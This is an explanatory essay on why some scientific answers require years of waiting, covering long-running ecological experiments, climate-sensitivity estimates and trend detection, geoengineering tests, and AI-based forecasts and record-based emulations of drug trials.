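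Researchers can answer some questions with a single season of data from a network of sites. Ecologists had argued for decades about whether the number of plant species peaks at intermediate productivity. Adler, Seabloom and colleagues (2011) compared 48 sites in the Nutrient Network and found that productivity is a poor predictor of the number of species. They measured existing vegetation, so they had no treatment effect to wait for.

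When there is an effect to wait for, more sites are a poor substitute for more years. Suppose that the measured effect varies between sites, between years in a way that all the sites share, and for reasons particular to one site in one year. The uncertainty in the average is then:

Variance of the average = site variance ÷ sites + shared year variance ÷ years + remaining variance ÷ (sites × years)

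If all three variances equal 1, measuring 100 sites for one year gives 0.01 + 1 + 0.01 = 1.02. Measuring 10 sites for ten years takes the same number of measurements and gives 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.21. Adding sites in a single year does not reduce the middle term.

The calculation overstates the problem of weather. A drought in Kansas does not usually coincide with one in Australia, so a worldwide network samples wet and dry conditions in the same year, and the variance that sites share may be small. But if all the sites start treatment together, they all reach the third year together, and adding more sites cannot reveal an effect that has not yet begun, just as adding patients to a drug trial cannot.

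*Drought intensity and duration interact to magnify losses in primary productivity* (Ohlert, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports on a network of experiments in 74 grasslands and shrublands on six continents, where researchers reduced rainfall for up to four years. Under most droughts, the loss of plant growth did not get worse with time, so the first year's loss predicted the fourth's fairly well. Under extreme droughts, expected at most once a century, the loss in the fourth year was about two and a half times that in the first. The team could tell these cases apart because they had many sites, but they still needed all four years to do so.

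### Organisms that breed fast

Laboratory ecosystems replace trees and elephants with bacteria, water fleas or other small organisms that pass through many generations in a year. They are most useful for testing whether something can happen, or whether a general theory holds under controlled conditions.

Theory predicts that a population close to collapse recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so this slowing should warn of the collapse. Drake and Griffen (2010) gradually reduced the food of water fleas in the laboratory and detected the slowing about 110 days, or eight generations, before the populations reached the critical point. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) looked for similar warnings in a whole lake by gradually adding a predatory fish, and found them more than a year before the food web had finished changing. The lake showed the same type of warning as the laboratory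 but with different timing, and the researchers still needed several years at the lake to check this.

Results about a particular species often carry over less well, because laboratory tests leave out the other species it lives with. The rotifer *Keratella taurocephala*, a tiny animal, tolerated acid poorly in laboratory tests, but it became more common in a Wisconsin lake that researchers acidified over six years. Knapp and colleagues explain that the acid also reduced the number of its predators, which affected it more than the acid's direct harm. A faster or more precise laboratory test would have led to the same wrong prediction, because it would still have left out the predators.

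Even experiments on fast-breeding organisms can take years. Richard Lenski has run 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* since 1988, at six or seven generations a day. After about 31,500 generations, in the experiment's fifteenth year, one population became able to feed on citrate, which had been in its flasks all along. The same number of generations would take almost 800,000 years for a tree that takes 25 years to reproduce. Unlike ecologists studying a forest, Lenski's group could also restart evolution from earlier points by thawing frozen samples. Citrate use re-evolved only in bacteria from the later generations, which suggests that it depended on earlier mutations.

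### Forecasting the later years

If researchers could predict an experiment's later years from its early ones, they could run shorter experiments. Recent tests of ecological forecasting have mostly covered much shorter periods. In *What can we learn from 100,000 freshwater forecasts?*, Olsson, Carey and colleagues (2025) compared forecasts that teams had submitted for seven US lakes, from 1 to 30 days ahead. The entries included both machine-learning models and models based on physical processes. Only 10 of 29 models predicted water temperature better than simple baselines, and 6 of 15 did so for dissolved oxygen. For temperature, the models based on physical processes were generally among the best, and accuracy fell as the forecasts extended further ahead.

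Clark, Ernest and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 years of monthly captures of nine desert rodent species in Arizona. Models that accounted for links between species made better forecasts than those that treated each species separately. This suggests that more capable models could extract more information from existing records.

Those records contain far more examples of short-term than long-term change. A 25-year series gives a model 300 months from which to learn what tends to happen next month, but only one 25-year period. Cusser and colleagues found just 28 suitable studies in one of the world's largest collections of long ecological experiments. More powerful AI might partly make up for this shortage by reasoning from how plants, microbes and nutrients interact. At BioCON, it would have had to work out how carbon dioxide would change the nitrogen supply under each group of grasses,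 which Reich and colleagues could not fully explain even with 20 years of data.

Asking a large language model to predict years 13 to 20 of BioCON from the first 12 years of data would not be a fair test, because its training data probably include papers about the reversal. Researchers would instead have to record the model's predictions for experiments that are still running and compare them with the results as they come in. Testing a prediction about year 20 of an experiment now in its fifth year would take 15 years.

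## How long does the climate take to give an answer?

Climate researchers have only one Earth and must compare it with its own past, whereas an ecologist can compare treated plots with an untreated one. Internal variability can hide a climate trend for a decade or two, though better measurements and statistics can shorten that wait. They cannot shorten the delay caused by the deep ocean, which takes centuries to warm, so much of the effect of today's carbon dioxide has yet to appear.

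### How many years a trend needs

Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give a formula for the number of years of monthly data that researchers need to detect a steady trend:

Years needed = [3.3 × (noise ÷ trend) × √((1 + φ) ÷ (1 − φ))]^(2/3)

The noise is the standard deviation of the monthly values around the trend line, and the trend is the change per year. Phi (φ) is the correlation between one month's deviation from the line and the next month's. Like the z values in Schoenfeld's formula, the 3.3 gives researchers a 90% chance of detecting the trend at the usual 5% significance level.

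If the noise is 0.1°C, the trend is 0.02°C a year and φ is 0.3, the formula gives a wait of about 8 years. Halving the noise or doubling the trend cuts the wait to about 5 years. The wait falls by less than half because a longer record both adds data and makes the line longer, so doubling the length of the record cuts the error in the slope to about a third.

For global temperature, a noise of 0.1°C is closer to the variation in yearly averages than in monthly ones. Yearly averages give researchers only a twelfth as many values, so if the noise and correlation stay the same, the wait is multiplied by the cube root of 12, to about 18 years. With half the noise, it is about 11 years. The 18-year wait is in line with the finding that temperature trends stabilise only over 15 to 20 years.

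Correlation lengthens the wait because a run of warm months can look like the start of a trend. With monthly noise of 10% and a trend of 5% a decade, researchers need 16.3 years if the months are independent and 23.4 years if φ is 0.5. A team that ignored the correlation would expect to detect the trend about seven years too soon. Planners also have to estimate φ, often from a short record. For ozone measurements at Tateno in Japan, the formula gives 13.6 years, but estimating φ from two years of data would leave a range of 9 to 20 years.

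Weatherhead and colleagues add that a volcanic eruption or a change of instrument can lengthen the wait by 50% or more, because researchers must separate the sudden jump from the gradual change. They can remove part of the noise if they know its cause, as Foster and Rahmstorf did when they subtracted the effects of El Niño, eruptions and the sun.

### What a better satellite would save

Low clouds are the largest source of uncertainty about *climate sensitivity*, the eventual global warming caused by a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. They reflect sunlight, so if warming thins them, the planet absorbs more heat and warms further. Satellites can measure how much sunlight clouds reflect, but the instruments have errors of their own. Cooke, Golub and colleagues (2016), in *Real Option Value for New Measurements of Cloud Radiative Forcing*, use a formula that separates these errors from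 natural variability:

(Error in the trend)² = (12 ÷ years³) × (natural variability + calibration error + orbital sampling error)

Each term in the second bracket is a variance multiplied by how long that kind of error lasts. Calibration errors are especially damaging because they can last for an instrument's whole life, so averaging over many months does not remove them. The table uses their figures for CERES, the current instruments, and for CLARREO, a proposed system that would check CERES against a much more accurate instrument in orbit. The last column is calculated from the formula.

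| | Natural variability | Calibration error | Sampling error | Wait compared with a perfect instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect instrument | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CERES checked by CLARREO | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 1.25 times |
| CERES alone | 0.29 | 10 | Almost 0 | 3.3 times |

Improving on CLARREO would save little more time, because natural variability accounts for half of its total. In *How good should a Fundamental Climate Data Record be?*, Roebeling estimates that even with perfect measurements, it would take at least 12 years to detect a trend of 0.8% a decade in clouds' effect on reflected sunlight, the strongest trend in a set of climate models. With poorer calibration, it would take more than 40 years. Wielicki, Cooke and colleagues estimate in *What is the Correct Level of National Investment in Climate Science?* that more accurate measurements could reveal cloud feedbacks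 20 years sooner.

In 2016 Cooke and colleagues expected a first version, CLARREO Pathfinder, to launch in 2020. According to NASA's *CLARREO Pathfinder*, the instrument left for the International Space Station on 15 May 2026, and the agency announced its first measurements in July. If successors continue the measurements and the trend is as strong as in Roebeling's example, researchers might detect it in about 2041. The late launch probably delayed detection by about six years, since the trend would have taken just as long to detect after a launch in 2020.

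Gaps in the record can add to the wait. According to *The Potential of a Multidecade Spaceborne Lidar Record to Constrain Cloud Feedback*, researchers using satellites that measure clouds with laser pulses might constrain one tropical cloud feedback with 70% confidence after 20 years of unbroken measurements, and another over the Southern Ocean after 29. The first such satellite, CALIPSO, stopped working in 2023, before its successor launched in 2024. NASA expects CLARREO Pathfinder's accuracy to make such gaps less damaging for measurements of reflected sunlight, because researchers could use a common standard to compare instruments that never flew at the same time.

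### Four decades of estimates

In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that climate sensitivity was between 1.5 and 4.5°C. The United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave the same range in 2013. In 2020, 25 scientists led by Steven Sherwood narrowed it to 2.6 to 3.9°C, with a probability of about two in three. When they varied their assumptions, the range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C. Members of the team concede in Carbon Brief's *Why low end climate sensitivity can now be ruled out* that this may not look like a massive improvement at first glance.

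They combined temperature records since the 1800s, evidence from ancient climates and studies of individual processes, according to Inter Press Service. Combining evidence can narrow the range of an estimate without new measurements. If three independent estimates each have an error of 1°C, their average has an error of about 0.6°C. But the estimates must be independent, because averaging does not remove a mistake they all share.

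Of the three, only the temperature record required people to keep measuring for more than a century. It did the most to rule out low values of climate sensitivity. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sherwood's team found values below 2°C hard to reconcile with the warming so far. High values are harder to rule out from the temperature record.

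### Why past warming leaves high values open

Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier (2025), in *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow*, use a simple model with two layers. The upper layer, which includes the surface and the top of the ocean, adjusts to extra heat in about 10 years, and the deep ocean in about 200. If the extra heat stays constant, the fast part of the warming is more than 99% complete after 50 years, but the slow part is only 22% complete. Two equations summarise the difference:

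Eventual warming = extra heat ÷ heat lost to space per degree

Warming in the first decades ≈ extra heat ÷ (heat lost to space per degree + heat passed to the deep ocean per degree)

Researchers call the early warming the *transient climate response*, defined as the warming at the moment carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year, which takes about 70 years. A doubling adds about 3.7 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. With a climate sensitivity of 3°C and a transient response of 1.6°C, each square metre loses 1.23 watts to space and passes 1.08 watts to the deep ocean for each degree of warming.

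If the planet loses less heat to space, so that climate sensitivity is 5°C instead of 3°C, the transient response rises only from 1.6 to 2.0°C. Eventual warming is 67% larger, but early warming is only 27% larger, because the deep ocean still takes up as much heat per degree as before. Researchers looking at the first decades would therefore see a much smaller difference than the eventual one.

Air pollution makes even that difference hard to detect. Particles from burning coal and oil reflect sunlight and brighten clouds, and Boardman and colleagues cite estimates that they offset between 0.6 and 1.6 watts per square metre. Suppose all other human influences have added 3.8 watts and the Earth has warmed by 1.3°C. If the particles offset 0.6 watts, the equations give a climate sensitivity of about 2.7°C. If they offset 1.6 watts, the same warming implies 6°C. This simple calculation exaggerates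 the range that researchers consider plausible, but it shows why the temperature record alone does not exclude high values. Cleaner air should gradually reduce the problem.

Bauer and colleagues simulated future observations of temperature and ocean heat to estimate how much researchers could learn by waiting. If climate sensitivity is 3°C, data from 2020 to 2050 would narrow the uncertainty about it by 42%, and the uncertainty about the transient response by 65%. If sensitivity is about 5°C, its uncertainty range would still be 2.9°C wide in 2100. Real researchers would probably learn more slowly, because the team used the same model to generate the data and to analyze them. The team also assumed that the heat lost per degree of warming does not depend on which parts of the planet warm first.

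The slow part matters less for predicting how warm it will be in 2100. In the simulation with a climate sensitivity of 3°C, thirty years of new data narrowed the range for warming in 2100 from 1.6°C to about 0.5°C. Climate sensitivity makes a large difference in later centuries. In *Climate Sensitivity*, Rovang describes two simulations with the same moderate emissions. In 2300, the world was 3.1°C warmer than before industrialisation with a climate sensitivity of 3°C, and 4.4°C warmer with a sensitivity of 4°C.

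### An ice age, a volcano and clouds

The deep ocean has had time to respond to past changes in climate, such as the last ice age, when the world stayed cold for thousands of years. Researchers use chemical traces in ice and sediment to estimate how much colder it was. They also estimate how much less heat the planet received because it had less carbon dioxide and more reflective ice. For example, if receiving 6 watts per square metre less heat cooled the planet by 5°C, a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds 3.7 watts per square metre, would warm it by 5 × 3.7 ÷ 6, or about 3.1°C.

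Like the comparison of fields abandoned at different times around Cedar Creek, this method relies on changes that have already happened, and it has a similar weakness. The ice-age world differed from today's in more than temperature. Its ice sheets changed where the planet cooled, and clouds respond differently depending on where temperatures change. Rovang reports that Hansen and colleagues estimated a climate sensitivity of 4.8°C in 2023, mainly from the change between ice ages and warmer periods. In 2024 Cooper and colleagues corrected for the different pattern of cooling in the last ice age and estimated 2.1 to 4.1°C. Better reconstructions of the ice age might settle this disagreement, but more years of thermometer readings would not.

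Volcanic eruptions are much quicker natural experiments. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991 and put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere, where it formed reflective particles. James Hansen's group at NASA forecast a global cooling of about 0.5°C, and temperatures fell by roughly that much in 1992. The cooler air also held less water vapour. Water vapour is a greenhouse gas, so the drying should have added to the cooling. Climate models reproduced the full cooling only if they included this effect, so within a few years researchers had good evidence for an important feedback.

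Pinatubo was much less useful for measuring climate sensitivity as a whole, because most of the particles fell out within about two years, before even the upper ocean had fully adjusted. In the two-layer model, with a typical upper-ocean depth and a heat loss that fades over about a year, the peak cooling is only about a sixth larger if climate sensitivity is 5°C than if it is 2°C. For a cooling of 0.5°C, the difference is less than 0.1°C. Researchers could hardly have measured it, because an El Niño was also warming the planet at the time.

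The physics of clouds provides evidence about the high values. Cooke and colleagues add up the main feedbacks to get the heat lost to space per degree of warming. Their average figures, leaving out the change in sunlight reflected by clouds, come to 1.55 watts per square metre. This gives:

Climate sensitivity = 3.7 ÷ (1.55 − cloud feedback)

If clouds reflect the same amount of sunlight as the climate warms, climate sensitivity is 2.4°C. If they let in an extra 0.3 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, it is 3.0°C. It rises to 3.9°C at 0.6 watts and 5.7°C at 0.9 watts. Each equal increase in the cloud feedback raises sensitivity by more than the last, so a modest error about clouds can make a very high value look possible.

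Researchers can study clouds without waiting for a long-term trend. They observe how low clouds change when a patch of ocean is unusually warm for a month, and they simulate small areas of sky in fine detail. Both methods have a problem like the one with the ponderosa pines, since clouds may respond differently to a warm month than to a century of warming. Combining cloud studies with evidence from ancient climates reduces the risk of error, because the two kinds of evidence are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

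### Estimates since 2020

Some of the newest estimates use satellite measurements of the Earth's *energy imbalance*, the difference between the heat the planet absorbs and the heat it gives off. Rovang reports that Myhre and colleagues (2025) examined the increase in this imbalance between 2001 and 2023, which models with low climate sensitivity did not reproduce. In 2026, Bimpiri and colleagues compared the same observations with many runs of each model instead of one. Models with a climate sensitivity of 3 to 5°C matched the size of the imbalance well. The team attributed the mismatch between the modelled and observed trends more to internal variability, or to errors in the heating applied to the models, than to low sensitivity.

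Boardman and colleagues cite another estimate by Hansen's team, from 2025, of about 4.5°C. It is based on evidence that the Earth has become less reflective. The table shows which of these estimates depended on decades of new measurements. The ranges do not all have the same confidence level.

| Estimate | Main evidence | Climate sensitivity | Did it need decades of new measurements? |
|---|---|---|---|
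| Charney, 1979 | Early climate models | 1.5–4.5°C | No |
| Sherwood, 2020 | Temperature records, ancient climates and physical processes | 2.6–3.9°C | Partly |
| Hansen, 2023 | Ice ages and warmer periods | 3.6–6.0°C | No |
| Cooper, 2024 | The last ice age | 2.1–4.1°C | No |
| Hansen, 2025 | The Earth's falling reflectivity | About 4.5°C | Yes |
| Bimpiri, 2026 | The energy imbalance | 3–5°C | Yes |

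Myhre's and Bimpiri's teams disagree about why the imbalance has risen, and longer satellite records should help answer that question. The rise should slow or reverse in the coming years if internal variability caused much of it, but continue as the planet warms if the cause was a strong cloud feedback. Changes in air pollution could make the two explanations harder to tell apart, so researchers will need to measure those too.

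### Testing sunlight reflection

Researchers could also change the climate on purpose and measure the result, for instance by reflecting sunlight with particles like those from Pinatubo. In *Can we test geoengineering?* (2011), MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues used a climate model to work out how long such a test would take. They simulated sunlight that weakened and strengthened in cycles of 2 to 64 years.

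Alternating between more and less cooling makes the effect easier to find, because greenhouse warming does not follow the same cycle. The method works somewhat like a drug trial in which each patient takes the drug and the placebo in turn, except that there is only one patient. The time required is:

Years = 1 ÷ (signal-to-noise ratio × strength × acceptable error)²

The signal-to-noise ratio is the response to a test of 1 watt per square metre divided by the natural variability in a year of data. In this model it is 0.83 for global temperature and 0.27 for rainfall over India. The acceptable error is a fraction of the response, so 0.25 means measuring the response to within 25%. The table applies the formula to three test strengths.

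| Strength of the test | Share of the cooling needed to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide | Global temperature response, to within 25% | Indian rainfall response, to within 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 watts per square metre | 14% | 93 years | 219 years |
| 1 watt per square metre | 27% | 23 years | 55 years |
| 2 watts per square metre | 54% | 6 years | 14 years |

Doubling the strength of the signal in an on-and-off test cuts the waiting time by 75%, while doubling a steady trend cuts it by only 37%. A trend moves further from its starting point every year, so waiting helps even when the trend is weak. The signal in an on-and-off test stays the same size, so waiting helps only by letting researchers average out the noise over more cycles.

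A quick test therefore has to be strong. A test of 1 watt per square metre would provide, for about two decades, more than a quarter of the cooling needed to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide. MacMynowski and colleagues acknowledge that "sub-scale deployment" would be an accurate name for tests large enough to detect globally. Even so, detecting any change in local temperature would take more than 50 years in most places. A country that suffered a drought during the test could not easily find out whether the test had caused it.

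The philosopher Martin Bunzl objects that a doctor can test a vaccine on one person without putting everyone else at risk, but nobody can close off part of the atmosphere. The campaigning website Geoengineering Monitor uses this argument in *Why geoengineering is untested and untestable* to call such tests an ethical problem that may be impossible to overcome. MacMynowski and colleagues reply to the narrower claim that only full-scale use could teach researchers anything. In their model, a decade of testing at 0.4 watts per square metre would show, with 90% confidence, that the transient response to a doubling of carbon dioxide is no more than 1.5°C above the measured estimate. This would help rule out the most dangerous possibilities but leave a wide range of possible responses. It would not answer Bunzl's point about consent, because even a weak global test affects everyone.

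Short tests can also give misleading results about rainfall. Land cools faster than the ocean, and the temperature difference between them drives the Indian monsoon. In the model, a two-year cycle changed Indian rainfall up to seven times as much per degree of global temperature change as a slow change in sunlight did. Researchers who extrapolated directly from a short test, or from Pinatubo, could greatly overestimate the loss of rain. They could also miss slow effects, such as changes in ocean currents, which no short test would reveal, however strong.

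Some questions about reflecting sunlight can be answered with experiments far too small to have a measurable effect on the climate. Researchers can release small amounts of particles to study how they spread and clump together, or spray sea salt to see whether it reaches the clouds. Such experiments could show whether a method reflects sunlight as intended, but researchers would still need climate models to predict how that would affect the monsoon.

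### What climate models can replace

A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into boxes and calculates how heat, air and water move between them. MacMynowski and colleagues ran 12 simulations of 500 years each, 6,000 years in total, using a model with boxes 3.75 degrees of longitude wide, or about 400 kilometres at the equator. Most clouds are much smaller than the boxes, so modellers have to approximate them, and different approximations lead to different climate sensitivities. Boardman and colleagues point out that the latest generation of models disagrees more about climate sensitivity than the previous one did.

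To check a model, researchers often run a *hindcast*, a simulation of a period that has already happened. They don't have to wait for the result, but a good match is weaker evidence than it looks, because modellers know the past temperatures when they build the model and because two errors can cancel out. A model with too much cooling from air pollution and too high a climate sensitivity can reproduce the past century's temperatures and still overestimate warming in the next century.

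Forecasts published in advance are better evidence, but someone has to wait for the outcome. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with it, and the number rose to 14 when the team allowed for differences between the expected and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences. These results give good reason to trust models on warming over a few decades, but they are much less informative about climate sensitivity because the slow part of the warming had hardly begun.

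#### Reading the future from many models

An *emergent constraint* is a relationship across many models between something researchers can measure now and something they want to predict. Boardman and colleagues calculated how much the world warmed between 1975–1985 and 2014–2024 in each of 31 models, and plotted this against the model's transient climate response. Models with more past warming generally had a higher response. The team fitted a line through the points and used it to estimate the transient response from the warming that thermometers had recorded. They got 1.81°C, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33°C.

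Adding the years since 2019 raised the estimate only slightly, even though 2023 and 2024 were the warmest years on record up to then. Most of the uncertainty came from the scatter of the models around the line, and little from the temperature record. A few more years of data would therefore narrow the range much less than closer agreement among the models would.

The method resembles testing a surrogate endpoint across many drug trials, and it can fail in the same way. Just as a marker for bowel cancer became less reliable when treatments changed, a relationship across climate models can weaken when modellers revise them. Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity*, found that a constraint based on natural fluctuations in global temperature and how long they persist worked less well in the newest models than in the previous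 generation. They recovered part of the lost information by adding each model's response to carbon dioxide over a limited period, and estimated a climate sensitivity of 3.0°C.

A relationship is more credible when there is a physical reason for it, because researchers who search through hundreds of measurable quantities will find some that line up with climate sensitivity by chance. Past and future warming both depend on how strongly the surface responds to extra heat, so it makes sense that one predicts the other. Thirty-one models provide less evidence than 31 independent experiments would, because modelling groups share code and assumptions.

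#### AI emulators

An *AI emulator* learns to imitate a climate model, or the observed atmosphere, from examples. Once trained, it can run far faster than a conventional model, so researchers can simulate the same decades thousands of times with slightly different starting conditions. This helps them separate internal variability from a trend. However, the observations contain no examples of the warmer climates that researchers most want to know about.

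NeuralGCM, a model Google researchers published in 2024, combines a conventional calculation of large-scale air movements with a neural network for clouds and other small-scale processes. The researchers trained it on past weather. When they supplied the sea temperatures, it tracked the observed climate well for several decades, but they reported that it did not extrapolate to substantially different future climates.

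Training on simulated warm climates can help. Also in 2024, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and their colleagues trained an emulator called ACE2-SOM on simulations run at different carbon dioxide levels until the climate settled. The emulator accurately reproduced the settled climate at a carbon dioxide level it had not been trained on. But when the researchers suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide, the simulated atmosphere moved to its new state unrealistically fast and violated the conservation of energy.

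Newer emulators may well correct such errors, for instance by enforcing conservation of energy or by training on climates that are still changing. But even a perfect emulator of a conventional model would copy that model's climate sensitivity, including any mistake about clouds. A more capable AI could help more by building a model that simulates clouds in fine detail. Researchers could test much of this model against existing satellite records, month by month and region by region, without waiting for the planet to warm. They would still need at least a dozen years of very accurate measurements to directly check its prediction of the long-term trend in clouds.

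## Can simulated patients and existing records replace a trial?

Medical researchers can also try to use existing data instead of waiting for a new trial. Some companies simulate trials, predicting a drug's effect from earlier trials and from what biologists know about the body. Other researchers apply a trial's rules to the health records of people who have already taken the drug. In *Mendelian randomization*, researchers compare people who inherited different versions of a gene, some of which act like a weak treatment that began at conception. These methods can give an answer in weeks or months because the data they use already cover years of people's lives.

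### Forecasts from virtual patients

In July 2026 BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, sent the news agency Reuters its forecasts for several drug trials whose results were not yet out. One was of del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy. BioinvestGPT forecast no significant benefit, although Novartis's chief executive expected sales to peak at $5 billion a year. The trial missed its goal in September. Beasley (2026) reports in *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* that by October the start-up had been right about five of six trials.

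| Drug | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Del-desiran, for muscular dystrophy | No significant benefit | Missed its goal |
| Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine | Success | Success |
| Wainua, for heart disease | Weak benefit | Weak benefit |
| Ziltivekimab, for heart disease | Failure | Failure |
| Vaxcyte's pneumococcal vaccine | Success | Success |
| Pelacarsen, for heart disease | Success | Failure |

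Six forecasts are too few to show how accurate a forecaster is. Someone tossing a coin would get at least five right about 11% of the time. Someone who predicted failure for every drug would have got three right, or four if a weak benefit counts as a failure. Getting five of six right is compatible with a long-run accuracy from 36% to almost 100%. In Phase III, someone who always predicts success is right 57.8% of the time, because that is the share of trials that succeed. It would take about 80 forecasts to show reliably that a forecaster with 75% accuracy does better than that.

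Some of the six trials were also easier to forecast than others. The melanoma vaccine had already reduced recurrences in a mid-stage trial, so a doctor who had read about it might well have made the same forecast. A fairer test would compare the simulation's forecasts with such a doctor's, on trials that someone else had chosen.

BioinvestGPT's outstanding forecasts include failure for two Phase III trials of Biogen's lupus drug litifilimab and for Phase II trials of the psoriasis pill zasocitinib in Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. Because these forecasts cover only two drugs, they add less evidence than forecasts for four separate drugs would. The industry analysis behind the 57.8% figure for Phase III found a success rate of only 28.9% in Phase II, so predicting that a Phase II trial will fail is right about 71% of the time without any simulation. Biogen's Diana Gallagher told Reuters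 that only two biologic drugs have won approval for lupus, so an algorithm that learns from past trials may tend to predict failure. Andy Plump, Takeda's head of research, doubts that AI is close to making "definitive predictions".

#### A forecast of the size of an effect

Perlman and colleagues tried to predict both whether a drug's trial would succeed and how well the drug would work. Yesil Science's *AI accurately predicted a major heart drug trial* (2026) describes how they used patient records and a database of facts about drugs to simulate VESALIUS-CV, the evolocumab trial. They forecast a hazard ratio of 0.78 after 54 months, and the real trial found 0.75 after 55. Yesil Science reports that Perlman's team finalised their model before the result was public. The paper's date alone does not prove this, because the team posted it in August 2026, nine months after ACC's *Effect of Evolocumab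 in Patients at High Cardiovascular Risk* (2025) had summarised the result.

A much simpler forecast, that the drug would work as well as it had in the earlier FOURIER trial, would have been nearly as accurate. FOURIER had found a 20% reduction in a very similar outcome, or a ratio of about 0.80. The difference between 0.78 and 0.80 is tiny compared with the margin of error in VESALIUS-CV (0.65 to 0.86). For that trial's second main outcome, which added procedures to reopen narrowed arteries, *Evolocumab in Patients without a Previous Myocardial Infarction or Stroke* gives a ratio of 0.81.

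Perlman and colleagues also tested their model on 22 finished heart trials with 24 comparisons between treatments. It predicted success with an F1 score of 0.83, a measure that combines the share of successes the model found with the share of its success predictions that were correct. If 17 of the 24 comparisons were successes, predicting success every time would also score 0.83. The model was good at telling which patients would have a heart attack or stroke, but that is different from predicting what a drug will do, just as a doctor can know that an elderly smoker is at high risk without knowing whether a new pill will help.

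#### Larger tests of language models

Researchers have tested general-purpose language models on many more forecasts, mostly about experiments other than large drug trials. In *SciPredict* (2026), leading models predicted the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences with 14% to 26% accuracy, compared with about 20% for human experts. The experts were much better at judging when their predictions were likely to be right. They were correct on 80% of the questions they considered predictable and 5% of those they considered unpredictable.

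Newer models have shown a similar weakness. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) asked models to estimate how likely various hypotheses were, half of which had turned out to be supported. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 rated a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one about three-quarters of the time, but their probabilities were so poorly calibrated that they scored no better than answering 50% every time. Further training on calibrated forecasting substantially improved smaller models, so this weakness may not last.

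A model's training data may also include the results of the finished trials it is tested on, as with the BioCON grassland experiment. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) examines this problem in forecasts of whether Phase III cancer trials would be completed. Even a perfect forecast of completion would not show that a drug works, because a trial can be completed without finding a benefit.

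### How much a forecast is worth

A prediction from a forecaster with a good record should change people's minds about whether a drug works. Critics of simulated trials often argue that a prediction is not evidence of benefit, which is too strong if taken literally. Suppose that 57.8% of the drugs entering Phase III work, and that a forecaster is right five times out of six, both for drugs that work and for drugs that don't. By Bayes' rule, a positive forecast multiplies the odds that a drug works by 5, which raises the probability to 87%.

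A successful trial is stronger evidence than simulated patients and existing records. If the trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works and a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring one that doesn't, success multiplies the odds that the drug works by 36, raising the probability from 57.8% to 98%. The trial also measures how large the benefit is and records side effects that nobody thought to simulate.

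Forecasts can still save time by helping companies choose which drugs to test. If companies ran four-year trials one after another and tested only drugs with a positive forecast, they would wait an average of 4.6 years for a success instead of 6.9. Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of the simulation company QuantHealth, asked Reuters whether it is still ethical to put patients in a trial "that most likely will fail". But companies that followed these forecasts would also reject one in six of the drugs that work, and they would not discover these mistakes because they would never run the trials.

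The forecaster's record may not carry over to a new kind of drug, either. BioinvestGPT's co-founder Bragi Lovetrue said of pelacarsen that "we got the mechanism wrong", because the simulation ignored inherited differences in the size of the particle that the drug lowers. The start-up could not have corrected this by simulating more patients:

(Total error)² = (error in the model)² + variation between patients ÷ number of patients

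Adding virtual patients shrinks only the last term, so a simulation of a million people can give a very precise answer to the wrong question, and the simulated patients will never reveal the error. Lovetrue learned of the error because thousands of real people had taken pelacarsen or a placebo for years.

### Repeating a trial in old records

When millions of people have already taken a drug, researchers can look up what happened to them. In *trial emulation*, they first describe the trial they would have liked to run, including who could join, which treatments it would compare, when follow-up would begin and which outcomes would count. They then search insurance claims or hospital records for people who met those conditions on the day they started one of the treatments. Because doctors chose the treatments instead of assigning them at random, the researchers match patients who were similar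 beforehand, or give some patients more weight, to make the groups comparable before counting the outcomes.

Choosing the starting date carelessly can make a useless drug look excellent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people have a disease and 100 die in the first six months. Half of the 900 survivors then start a drug that does nothing, and 50 people in each half die over the next six months. A researcher who compares everyone who ever took the drug with everyone who did not gets this result:

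| | People | Deaths in the year | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever took the drug | 450 | 50 | 11% |
| Never took the drug | 550 | 150 | 27% |

The drug seems to cut deaths by 59% because people had to survive six months to start it, an error called *immortal time bias*. The researcher can avoid it by following both groups only from six months onward, which gives 50 deaths among 450 people in each. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish study that emulated IDEAL, a trial of when to start dialysis. Like the trial, the study found that starting early made little difference to deaths, while conventional analyses with this kind of bias reversed the result.

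#### How often emulations agree with trials

A US-based team launched RCT-DUPLICATE in 2020 to find out how well emulation works. The researchers copied 32 randomised trials using three collections of insurance claims, two of which went back to 2003 and 2004. According to *Design differences explain variation in results*, they chose trials that were relevant to regulators' decisions and whose treatments, entry rules and outcomes they could find in claims data. The correlation between the emulated and real effects was 0.82 for all 32 trials and 0.93 for the 16 they could copy most closely.

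Wang and colleagues pooled 106 comparisons between an emulation and a trial, including most of those from RCT-DUPLICATE, and found weaker agreement.

| | All 106 comparisons | The 62 closest copies |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between emulated and real effects | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Difference small enough to be due to chance | 79% | 87% |
| Emulated effect within the trial's margin of error | 69% | 79% |
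| Same conclusion about statistical significance | 50% | 58% |

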